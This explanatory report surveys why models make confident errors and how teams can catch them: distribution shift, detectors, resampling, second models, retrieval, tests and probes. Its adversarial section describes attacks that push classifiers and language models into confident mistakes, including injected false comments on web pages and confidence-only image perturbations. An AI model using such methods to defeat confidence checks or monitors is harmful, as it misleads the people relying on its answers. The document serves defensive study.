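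Missing information may explain some of these errors. Galici and colleagues imagine a maths course where most past students already knew the material and skipped the videos. A model trained on their records learns that little time on videos predicts success. It then confidently predicts a pass for a student who skips the videos because they are struggling. The data do not record prior knowledge, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish struggling students from those who already knew the material.

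Some sentence patterns can also cause confident errors in a familiar language. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, Mikami and Yanaka (2026) tested whether models understand Japanese words meaning "also" or "only". "Taro might have come too" presupposes, or takes for granted, that someone else came. "Only Taro came" and "Taro did not come" have opposite meanings but look almost identical in Japanese.

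In three models adapted to or trained on Japanese, more than 60% of the errors made with more than 95% confidence involved presuppositions or such look-alike sentences. In two of the models, the share was more than 90%. One of those two, LLM-jp-4-8B, answered 83% of all the questions correctly but only 34% of those about presuppositions. Replacing the nouns and verbs seldom changed its answers, so unfamiliar vocabulary was not the cause.

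Presupposition questions made up 18% of the dataset, which suggests strong clustering. Mikami and Yanaka do not report what share of confident answers came from the two problem types, so the ratio of error share to answer share can't be calculated. If that answer share were 40%, the two types' 90% share of the errors would give a ratio of 2.25.

Confident errors can be common on questions that are hard but not new. The company pairs use profiles of ordinary businesses, and Du and colleagues found that for three of the better models, between 32% and 40% of high-confidence answers were wrong. The models could choose between only two confidence levels, so "high" may include confidence well below 95%. An answer counted as correct only if all four parts were right. Two human annotators working independently agreed on all four parts for only 69% of the pairs, so some of the models' errors may be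 defensible judgments.

### Separating the causes

The white-dog experiment best isolates the effect of absence from the training data, because a white dog is no harder to recognise than a black one and the researchers chose which the model was trained on. The experiment is less realistic, however, because they built large gaps into the data and their main results come from simple decision trees. Translated questions isolate the effect of language in a similar way, provided the translation is good.

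Corrupted images differ from the training data, but they are also harder to label. The scene and its label stay the same, but cloud hides the ground, so even a model trained on many cloudy images would do worse. The fall in accuracy to 15% under the heaviest cloud may therefore be partly unavoidable. Lehmann and colleagues' evidence on confidence is more informative, because a model could in principle give lower confidence when little of the ground is visible.

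A change of course cannot explain the errors in the student predictions, but we can't tell whether they come from rare kinds of student, hard cases or missing information. The Japanese sentences use common words, but their inference patterns might be rare in training text, and developers seldom publish enough of that text for anyone to check. Popularity is only a proxy for how often a fact occurred in training.

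A team can more easily separate the causes in its own work. The invented team could convert several hundred old records with known answers to the new format and run the model on them again. If the confident error rate rose from about 1% towards 20%, the format would be the cause. If it stayed near 1%, the new-format cases must differ in some other way. The team could then look for old-format records of the same kind and check whether the model gets those wrong too.

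### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each case a score for how unlike the training data it is. The simplest uses the model's own confidence. Hein and colleagues set such a detector to pass 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how many unfamiliar images it also let through:

| Unfamiliar images | Let through, normal training | Let through, extra training on noise |
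|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 72% | 71% |

The extra training helped greatly with images that looked nothing like the originals, but hardly at all with similar photographs of new objects. These classifiers are old and small, but a change of record format probably resembles the second row more than the first.

The difference matters for the invented team. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of the 5,400 confident answers in the old format. If it also flagged 88% of the 600 in the new format, as with house numbers after the extra training, the team would review about 800 answers and find 109 of the 180 errors. The error rate among the unreviewed answers would be 1.4%. If it flagged only 29% of the 600, the team would review about 440 answers and find 38 errors, and the error rate among the rest would be 2.6%, not much below the original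 3%. Since the format is visible in the file, the team could send all 600 to review without a detector for this change.

The inputs that differ most from the training data are also not always the ones a model gets wrong. On the cat and dog images, picking the confident answers furthest from the training data found errors less efficiently than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, even though the search didn't use the training data. A white dog, for example, may look quite close to the white cats that the model has seen.

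Changed data is also harder to detect in some models. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much corrupting an image changed the models' internal representations of it. The representations changed less in the satellite models than in the others, though they lost just as much useful information. Images whose representations changed more than the median and that the model got wrong with over 90% confidence made up about 14% of the total for the satellite models and 6% for the others. A detector that monitors internal change would therefore have a weaker signal in the models that make more of these confident errors.

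Filters designed to detect errors directly have had modest success. The one in *TrustAgent-RFF* kept 59.5% of the high-confidence radio identifications and lowered their error rate from 39.6% to 32.4%. That implies it held back about 405 of every 1,000 confident answers, including about 203 errors. Discarding 405 at random would have removed about 160 errors.

Another approach checks whether an answer stays the same after small edits to the input, such as blurring. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), confidence on noisy images exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. Adding these checks to confidence improved error detection by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the detector on images with the same kind of noise, but by 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images only. The method works for a kind of change on which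 a team has already graded the model's answers, and such a team could also just measure the error rate.

A change in the mix of cases is easier to correct for than a change in the cases themselves. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a rule for accepting answers to requests to a virtual assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75% of the accepted answers were right. Adjusting the rule for the new mix restored accuracy to 94%, but the rule then accepted only 46% of cases.

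A detector that looks only at inputs cannot find a change in the right answers. If a regulation changes but the forms stay the same, every case looks familiar. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, a change that affected 5% of outcomes could be repaired only with newly graded cases, and coverage roughly halved. When the change affected 10% of outcomes, the recalibrated rule accepted nothing. Routine monitoring was too slow to protect the answers already given. After 2,000 checks, it had detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% change.

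## Confident errors produced by adversarial inputs

Someone who wants the model to be wrong looks for cases it gets wrong, or alters a case until the model fails, whereas a new record format affects whichever cases happen to use it. A confident error rate measured on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show how the model will do on adversarial inputs.

### How one sender can get round a low error rate

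Outside the new format, about 1% of the invented team's confident answers are wrong. Suppose a sender tries many different cases and can tell when the model has made a mistake, for instance because the team pays a claim it should have refused. If each confident answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that n of them include at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 300, this is 95%. The sender can then resubmit the successful case with new names and dates. If the model makes the same mistake on all 100 copies, the confident error rate on those copies is 100%, while the rate on everyone else's cases stays the same. The team's overall rate would rise only from 3% to 4.6%, or 280 errors in 6,100 confident answers.

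A model can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary cases and still make confident errors on adversarial inputs. Calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases, and an attacker supplies a different mix.

Bennette and colleagues selected unaltered images on which a classifier made more errors than its confidence implied. They measured the smallest change that would make the classifier relabel each image, then picked the original images that needed the least change given the classifier's confidence. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the classifier was nearly calibrated, the first 20 picks contained about four times as many errors as its confidence implied. The ratio was still above two after 50 picks, while random picks contained roughly the implied number of errors. The search did not use the correct labels, whereas someone who submits a false claim already knows that it is false.

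### Why confidence offers little protection

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with one of the first adversarial examples. They changed images so slightly that a person could barely see the difference, but a classifier switched its label. Soon afterwards, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented images that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence. A classifier could, for example, be certain that white static was a lion, and no practical confidence threshold would have stopped such errors.

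A classifier computes its confidence from the same scores as its answer, so a change to the input can affect both. With two labels, if the leading label's score is ahead by d, its confidence is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The model picks a wrong label as soon as d is above zero, when its confidence in that label is just over 50%. Its confidence reaches 95% when d is about 2.94, so an attacker has to push the scores further in the same direction to get past the invented team's threshold. A threshold can stop weak attacks, and Galil and El-Yaniv note that an image altered just enough to change its label may be classified with low confidence.

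### Attacks that change only the confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv altered images so that a classifier kept its original label but became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. They tested several classifiers on 50,000 photographs. With full access to one of them, EfficientNet-B0, they changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the range from black to white. The classifier was still right 77.7% of the time, but almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were now wrong.

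A team that monitored only accuracy would not notice such an attack. The invented team's model would still make 1,180 errors in 10,000 cases. But if an attack raised the other 1,000 errors above the threshold and pushed 1,000 right answers below it, the 6,000 accepted answers would contain 1,180 errors instead of 180, and the confident error rate would rise from 3% to about 20%.

The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a type of classifier trained to decide which images to reject. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.7% to about 8%. Attackers without access to the target can prepare their changes on other models. Changes prepared this way raised EfficientNet-B0's average error rate across all levels of coverage from 7% to 19%. Attackers with full access raised it to 55%.

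The attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker without this knowledge could rely on another accurate model, or might instead raise confidence in a profitable answer, such as approval of a loan.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, ran a similar attack on four models that answer questions about images. Each pixel could change by up to about 3% of the range from black to white, roughly six times as much as in the attack above, but every word of the answer had to stay the same. Before the attack, the median AUROC of seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Afterwards it was at most 0.09, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones. When the attacker didn't know which answers were right and used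 the model's original confidence as a guide, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested.

The researchers also simulated a deference rule that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the rule accept 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After the researchers adjusted the results to each model's normal error rate, the accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers as a whole in 8 of 12 combinations of model and question set. When the attack targeted the rule's own score, this was true in all 12, so a team under such an attack would get more accurate answers on average by accepting everything.

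This attacker needs access to the model's internal calculations, which anyone has for a model they can download. The attacker also had to prepare separate changes for each image, and these did not work on other models. The result is therefore most relevant to teams that use open models on images from outsiders.

### Altered text

The invented team relies on stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested such confidence in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* by editing questions to lower it while trying to preserve their meaning. One attack replaced, swapped or removed words. Across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, it lowered average confidence by only 7.6 points but changed 42% of the originally correct answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 4.8 points and 13%. Because the attack could delete words, some of the edited questions may no longer have had the same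 right answer.

Lower confidence by itself mostly sends more cases to reviewers. Changed answers are more dangerous to a deference rule. Even when the researchers deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, so many changed answers could remain above the threshold, although confidence fell most on questions where the answer changed. The researchers did not try to raise confidence, and they expected attacks of that kind to have less room to increase it because it was already high. The models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

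False statements can do more damage than odd wording. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including two versions of Jev, that were built to make quick decisions and report their confidence. Each of 1,440 arithmetic tasks appeared on an invented web page with the relevant figures, a comment from an outsider and answer buttons. The researchers changed only the comment, which either asserted a false result or gave the figures a false meaning, for example that a displayed 2 stood for −2.

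| Model | Ordinary comment: confidence / accuracy | False result: confidence / accuracy | False meaning: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 93% / 95% | 83% / 37% | 76% / 37% |
| Jev 1.14 | 95% / 96% | 86% / 80% | 80% / 27% |
| Luna Decisions | 77% / 79% | 79% / 34% | 55% / 45% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 90% / 94% | 89% / 43% | 79% / 40% |

All four models were well calibrated on the ordinary pages, with an ECE below 0.04. Jev 1.13 got 1,365 tasks right on those pages. When the comment asserted a false result, the model got 838 of the same tasks wrong, 631 of them with a confidence of at least 0.8. Even if all 527 of its correct answers were equally confident, at least 54% of its confident answers on these tasks were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold did not reliably remove the errors and sometimes increased the error rate among the remaining answers.

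Resistance to one kind of false comment did not predict resistance to the other. Jev 1.14 handled false results much better than its predecessor did, but handled false meanings worse. False results misled the models more often on hard tasks, where the models had more trouble checking them, while false meanings misled them more often on easy tasks, because the models calculated correctly from a false premise.

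An attacker can also change a text's style without changing its claims. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three small language models whether news articles were real or fake. The articles had been rewritten so that fake news read like a reputable newspaper and real news read like a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while confidence stayed high. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.016 to about 0.34. In a separate comparison with neutral rewriting, sensational or emotional rewriting caused nearly all the damage. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unfamiliar with articles like the rewritten ones, in which case the attacker would be exploiting ordinary distribution shift.

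Larger models can also fail badly. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested language models on artificial collections of web pages and found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% in the standard version to 18% in the adversarial one, and that calibration also worsened.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to a model's training data so that it learns to label them correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this defence, and also ensembles, against an attacker with full access. The last three columns give the average error rate among accepted images across all levels of coverage, by the largest change allowed to a pixel:

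| Classifier | Accuracy | No change | 0.05% change | 0.5% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinary training | 77.7% | 7% | 29% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarial training | 76.6% | 7% | 14% | 57% |
| One ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7% | 27% | 56% |
| Ten ResNet50s, averaged | 77.8% | 6% | 13% | 51% |

Both defences roughly halved the error rate under the smaller attack, but neither helped much against the larger one. The smaller change is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so resisting it has little practical value. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training failed because it uses changes large enough to alter the label. They suggest training on their own attack instead, but did not test this.

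Training can also directly lower confidence on altered inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise, but their method hardly helped with photographs of new objects. Khanmohammadi and colleagues mention other methods that guarantee a limit on confidence when an input changes only slightly. None of these methods guarantees that right answers will still rank above wrong ones in confidence.

Khanmohammadi's group trained small programs to estimate confidence from a model's internal state while resisting the group's attack. More resistance made the estimates less informative. For one model and question set, the least resistant version had an AUROC of 0.87 on unaltered images and 0.06 under attack. The most resistant version had an AUROC of 0.63 on unaltered images and 0.39 under attack, which is still worse than chance. The researchers did not try retraining the underlying models, which might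 work better.

A separate checker did better as long as the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images designed to fool only the answering model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to the checker. A team that uses a checker therefore has good reason to keep the checker's scores from the people who submit cases.

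Some defences seem to work until they face an attack designed for them. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of an input, appeared to withstand input changes prepared for the original model but failed against an attack adapted to the smoothing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this only to a limited extent. They also found that heavy image compression reduced the range over which an attacker could move the model's confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

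Defences for text have had mixed results. Obadinma and Zhu tried paraphrasing prompts before the model read them, but this also changed its confidence in answers to harmless prompts. Filters missed most of the altered prompts. Li and colleagues told their models to ignore outside comments, which cut the attacks' success rate against Jev 1.13 from 62% to 10% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Luna Decisions still failed 42% of the time. The instruction is also no use when a comment contains information the task needs. Telling Jev 1.13 to weigh comments cautiously made false results less effective but false meanings more effective.

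A short period of reasoning helped much more. Luna Decisions and GPT-6 Luna share a base model, but GPT-6 Luna can reason before it answers. On 48 tasks with both kinds of false comment and an instruction to be cautious, GPT-6 Luna got 96% right and Luna Decisions 39%. GPT-6 Luna was slower, averaging 1.9 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, but it also got all 48 ordinary tasks right. This is the most encouraging result for a team that can wait two seconds. However, the test was small, and the researchers wrote the false comments in advance, whereas an opponent could keep changing a comment until it fooled the model.

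### Attacks compared with ordinary errors

None of these studies measures how many confident errors in real use come from attacks and how many from ordinary cases. They report how often attacks succeed, and a team would also need to know how often people attempt them. If a is the share of confident answers that someone has attacked, and the confident error rates are rₐ for those answers and rₒ for the rest, the share of confident errors due to attacks is

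a × rₐ / (a × rₐ + (1 − a) × rₒ)

Suppose rₐ is 54%, the minimum for Jev 1.13 on the tasks with false results, and rₒ is 3%, as for the invented team. If one in 1,000 confident answers came from an attack, attacks would cause about 2% of the confident errors. If about one in 19 did, attacks would cause half of them.

Even a small share of adversarial inputs could cause large losses, because attackers can choose the cases where they gain the most from a wrong answer. Complaint counts would also underestimate the problem, since a person who profits from an error has no reason to report it.

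## Checks that can catch an error the model is sure of

The 180 wrong answers that the hypothetical team accepts each month have all passed the confidence threshold. To find them without reviewing all 6,000 accepted answers by hand, the team needs a check that can flag answers even when the model is confident. Such a check takes time and computing, and it also flags some right answers, which reviewers must then read. Because 5,820 of the accepted answers are right, a check that wrongly flagged only 3% of them would send about 175 to review, almost as many as the 180 wrong answers.

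### Asking the same model again

The team can ask the model each question several times and accept the answer only if its answers agree. This needs no second supplier and no access to the model's internals, but five answers cost about five times as much as one.

Ding tested how far agreement among a model's repeated answers can be trusted. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course ran GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and two smaller versions on four-option graduate-level science questions and on competition mathematics. Each run collected 50 answers to one question, for 265,000 answers in all. On the science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers matched in 77% of runs. In 48% of those runs, the matching answer was wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%).

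GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with an average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, but its most common answer was right slightly less often. In a smaller test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran the question, even though they all wrote their own prompts. A few of these cases may reflect faulty answer keys.

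*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), an audit of the small on-device model that Apple offers app developers, found that repeating a question revealed errors much better than the model's stated confidence did. On factual questions, stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fifteen features that a user could see, such as length and hedging, did little better at 0.55. Agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics.

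The researchers then had the system decline to answer whenever the samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, the model alone had given 44 right answers and 59 confident wrong ones. With the check, it answered only 29 questions, 24 of them correctly. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 57% to 17%, but the system left 72% of the questions unanswered.

These results are compatible because the two studies examined different kinds of confident errors. Apple's model stated about 99% confidence for nearly everything, so its confident errors included many guesses that changed when the researchers asked again. Ding measured confidence by how consistently the model gave the same answer, so every confident error in that audit was one the model had already repeated. Even in the Apple test, five of the 29 consistent answers were wrong.

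A little arithmetic shows which errors repetition exposes. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability s each time, the chance that four more samples all match it is s⁴:

| Chance of the wrong answer each time (s) | Four more samples all match | Ten more samples all match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% |

Extra samples help with the middle row but hardly at all with the last, which is the stable miscalibration Okutomi described. The errors that Huang and colleagues resampled persisted about 70% of the time. If the team's errors persisted as often, about 126 of the 180 errors would get through.

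Changing a question slightly can expose errors that repeating it does not. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content in only 56% of cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 35%. Some of their agreement therefore came from a preference for certain positions, and both models chose option D too rarely regardless of where the right answer was. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), reordering the options also helped to flag errors by a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while comparing the model with a less precise copy of itself added almost nothing. However, reordering cannot correct a model's false belief about the content of an option.

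Ding calculated that stopping repeated sampling as soon as the samples reached a consensus would have cut the number of samples by 60%, with no increase in errors.

### Asking another model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes, so it can catch some errors that the first would keep repeating. It catches fewer the more often both models fail on the same questions.

Suppose two models each get 5% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. If instead 40% of one model's errors are shared by the other, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, eight times as many:

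| | Independent errors | 40% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 92% |
| Models disagree | 9.5% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 2% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Models that make the same errors disagree less often, so a team that chose its second model for agreeing with the first would pick the worse checker.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

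share both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The 2% in the example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37. If a second model shared 40% of the hypothetical team's confident errors, it would expose 108 of the 180 and miss 72. If it also wrongly disputed about 3% of the right answers, as in the example, reviewers would read about 290 cases, and the confident error rate among the rest would fall from 3% to 1.3%.

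#### How often models share errors

Ding's exploratory comparison suggests that models from different companies often share wrong answers. Of 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the same 14 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model picked each letter when wrong, chance would produce about five matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, which could be luck. The samples are very small, but each model had usually given these wrong answers with high agreement among its own answers.

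Much larger studies have had similar results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a convincing wrong option can mislead any model, but a team whose cases contain similar traps may see the same shared errors.

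Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote often picked a different one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

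Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. Any vote or routing rule that picks one of the models' answers will also get those problems wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed about 95%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual 5.2%. A team that plans to use several models should count the cases on which they all fail, since testing them in pairs can make the group look safer than it is.

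The evidence is mixed for the common advice to use a second model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading true-or-false judgments from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (ρ of 0.26 versus 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. With another way of reading the judgments, it was higher, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%. A checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its model family.

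#### What a second model still catches

A second model can still help when asking the first one again doesn't expose an error. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) looked at the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most. Within this group, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. On a set of short factual questions, adding this disagreement to GPT-4o's own consistency raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gain was smaller, from 0.53 to 0.58. The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of a document can differ a great deal, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error.

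The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had the second model read the answer and measured the probability it assigned to each token. Their score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a less probable answer scores higher. This takes one quick pass. On MMLU, the mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

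On school mathematics, the surprise score had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for having the second model solve the problem and comparing answers. Asking the second model whether the answer was right barely beat chance on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.52. The surprise score also failed when the second model had the same gaps in knowledge as the first. For one pair of 7-billion-parameter models with almost equal accuracy on trivia, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

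### Checking against the world

A calculator's total doesn't change when a model keeps repeating a wrong one or when other models agree with it. Checks like this can catch errors that a model makes consistently or shares with other models, because the results don't depend on what any model learned in training. These checks can also fail, for example when a source is outdated or a test is badly chosen, but such failures have little to do with the model's confidence.

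#### Retrieving a source

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to the model or compares the model's answer with them. This adds a search and a longer prompt to each case. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested retrieval on trivia with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model answered 54.2% of questions correctly from memory and 72.7% with up to five retrieved documents.

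To save money, a system can search only when the model's confidence is low, but it then misses confident errors, which are the ones a deference rule lets through. When Qwen3-4B searched only if its confidence was below 0.9, it searched on 31% of questions and its accuracy rose by 10.6 points, compared with 17.8 points when it searched on every question. Much of the difference was probably due to confident errors that the system never looked up. After training to make its confidence better calibrated, the model got 95% of the possible gain while searching on 58% of questions.

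The sensible policy for a team hunting confident errors is to look up a source for the answers it is about to accept. In Xu and colleagues' earlier experiment, supplied passages removed confident errors about as well as other errors, which suggests that high confidence does not make an error much harder to correct. Retrieval still misses an error when the collection lacks the answer or repeats the mistake, or when the model misreads a good passage. Qwen3-4B remained wrong on more than a quarter of the questions even with documents.

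#### Running code and proving results

If the answer is a program, the team can run it on inputs for which it knows the right output. If the answer is a figure calculated from a record, a short script can recalculate it. Running the code usually takes very little effort, but someone has to write the tests. The tests catch any error that affects the output for a tested input, whether the model was 60% or 99.9% confident. They miss errors on untested inputs and any misunderstanding of the task that also shaped the tests. Such a shared misunderstanding can easily occur when one model writes both the program and its tests.

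Formal proof removes the problem of untested inputs. A proof that a sorting program works, for example, covers every list the program could receive. Someone states the claim in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows from fixed rules. This check does not cover whether the formal statement captures what the person wanted, so a correct proof of the wrong statement passes. Writing precise statements takes skill, and most everyday questions, such as whether a customer's complaint is justified, cannot be stated this way.

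#### Simple consistency rules

Often a team can't compute the right answer but knows that certain answers are impossible. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that check for such answers. One rule flagged cars that vanished from a video for a moment and then came back. Another flagged heart readings in which the diagnosis switched back and forth within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition.

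Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 flagged outputs per rule and found that the model had erred in 88% to 100% of them. In the traffic video, the rules caught errors in detections with higher confidence than about 94% of all detections. The rules were usually right when they flagged an output, but these figures don't measure how many errors they missed. For example, a rule about flickering can't catch a car that the model misses in every frame.

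The same limit applies to text. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so a check for contradictions can catch the error without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check is likely to miss a firmly held misconception. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in the same 10 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of them. The check catches 6 shared errors and misses 4. In the experiments, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' ordinary outputs, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

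#### Where no such check exists

Some answers can't be checked against known facts when the team must decide. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens. Whether a post is offensive or an applicant deserves an exception depends on judgment, and reviewers may disagree. Other answers depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as what two people agreed on the phone. In these cases the team can only compare the answer with other opinions, from the same model, other models or people.

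Many of the invented team's cases probably combine parts a program can check with parts that need judgment. A program can confirm that a claim was filed before the deadline and that the amounts add up, but whether the damage was accidental remains a judgment. The checkable parts are still worth checking, but passing those checks is not evidence about the rest.

### Reading the model's internal activity

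A probe is a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The simplest probe gives each number a weight and adds them up:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · h + b)])

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using answers they have already graded. After that, running the probe takes almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models seldom give their customers. Unlike the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier, a probe is meant to predict the error itself.

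A probe could catch a confident error if the model holds information that it doesn't use in its answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports evidence of this. The researchers trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both worked well, and they often pointed to different options. However, a probe trained on right answers may partly learn to do the task itself, instead of detecting information already in the model.

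Probes can do well on familiar kinds of question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted, before a model had written any of a program, whether the program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based only on prompt length. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

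Probes are weakest on new kinds of data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes with strong results on familiar data "largely fail to generalise" to new data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted, which is close to what a team needs after a second model has agreed with the first. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets. Earlier work cited in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) may explain why probes still succeed on trivia. It found that they transfer between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but not between very different ones.

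Researchers who build these tools are cautious about them. Gorbett and colleagues call the signal they found "somewhat domain-specific", and the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* ends with "Mostly Not". The method in that paper needs only 50 example questions and answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.69. Most published figures also cover all of a model's answers, so a probe might score well by finding errors that low confidence would have revealed anyway. The team should therefore ask for the AUROC among answers above its confidence threshold.

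For now, a probe is better for choosing which accepted answers people should review than for clearing answers for release. On a set of simple factual claims, the 10% that Gorbett and colleagues' detector ranked most suspicious contained 78% of the errors the two models shared. If the invented team had a probe that good for its own cases, it could find about 140 of the 180 errors by reviewing the 600 accepted answers ranked most suspicious. The team would first have to grade several hundred of its own answers, and do so again whenever the cases or the model changed.

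### Which check catches which error

The table covers errors the model makes with confidence above the threshold. The entries for code and formal proof are based on how those checks work, and the others are based on the experiments above.

| Check | Guess that changes when repeated | Stable error of one model | Stable error that models share | Missing or outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
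| Same question again | Usually catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the answers vary |
| Options reordered | Usually catches it | Only if it depends on position | Only if it depends on position | Only if the answers vary |
| Another model | Often catches it | Often catches it | Misses it | Only if the other model has the information |
| Retrieved source | If the source covers the point | If the source covers the point | If the source covers the point | If the source is complete and current |
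| Running code | If a test covers it | If a test covers it | If a test covers it | Only if the tests include the information |
| Formal proof | Catches any invalid step | Catches any invalid step | Catches any invalid step | Misses it if the formal statement is wrong |
| Consistency rule | If the answer breaks the rule | If the answer breaks the rule | If the answer breaks the rule | Rarely catches it |
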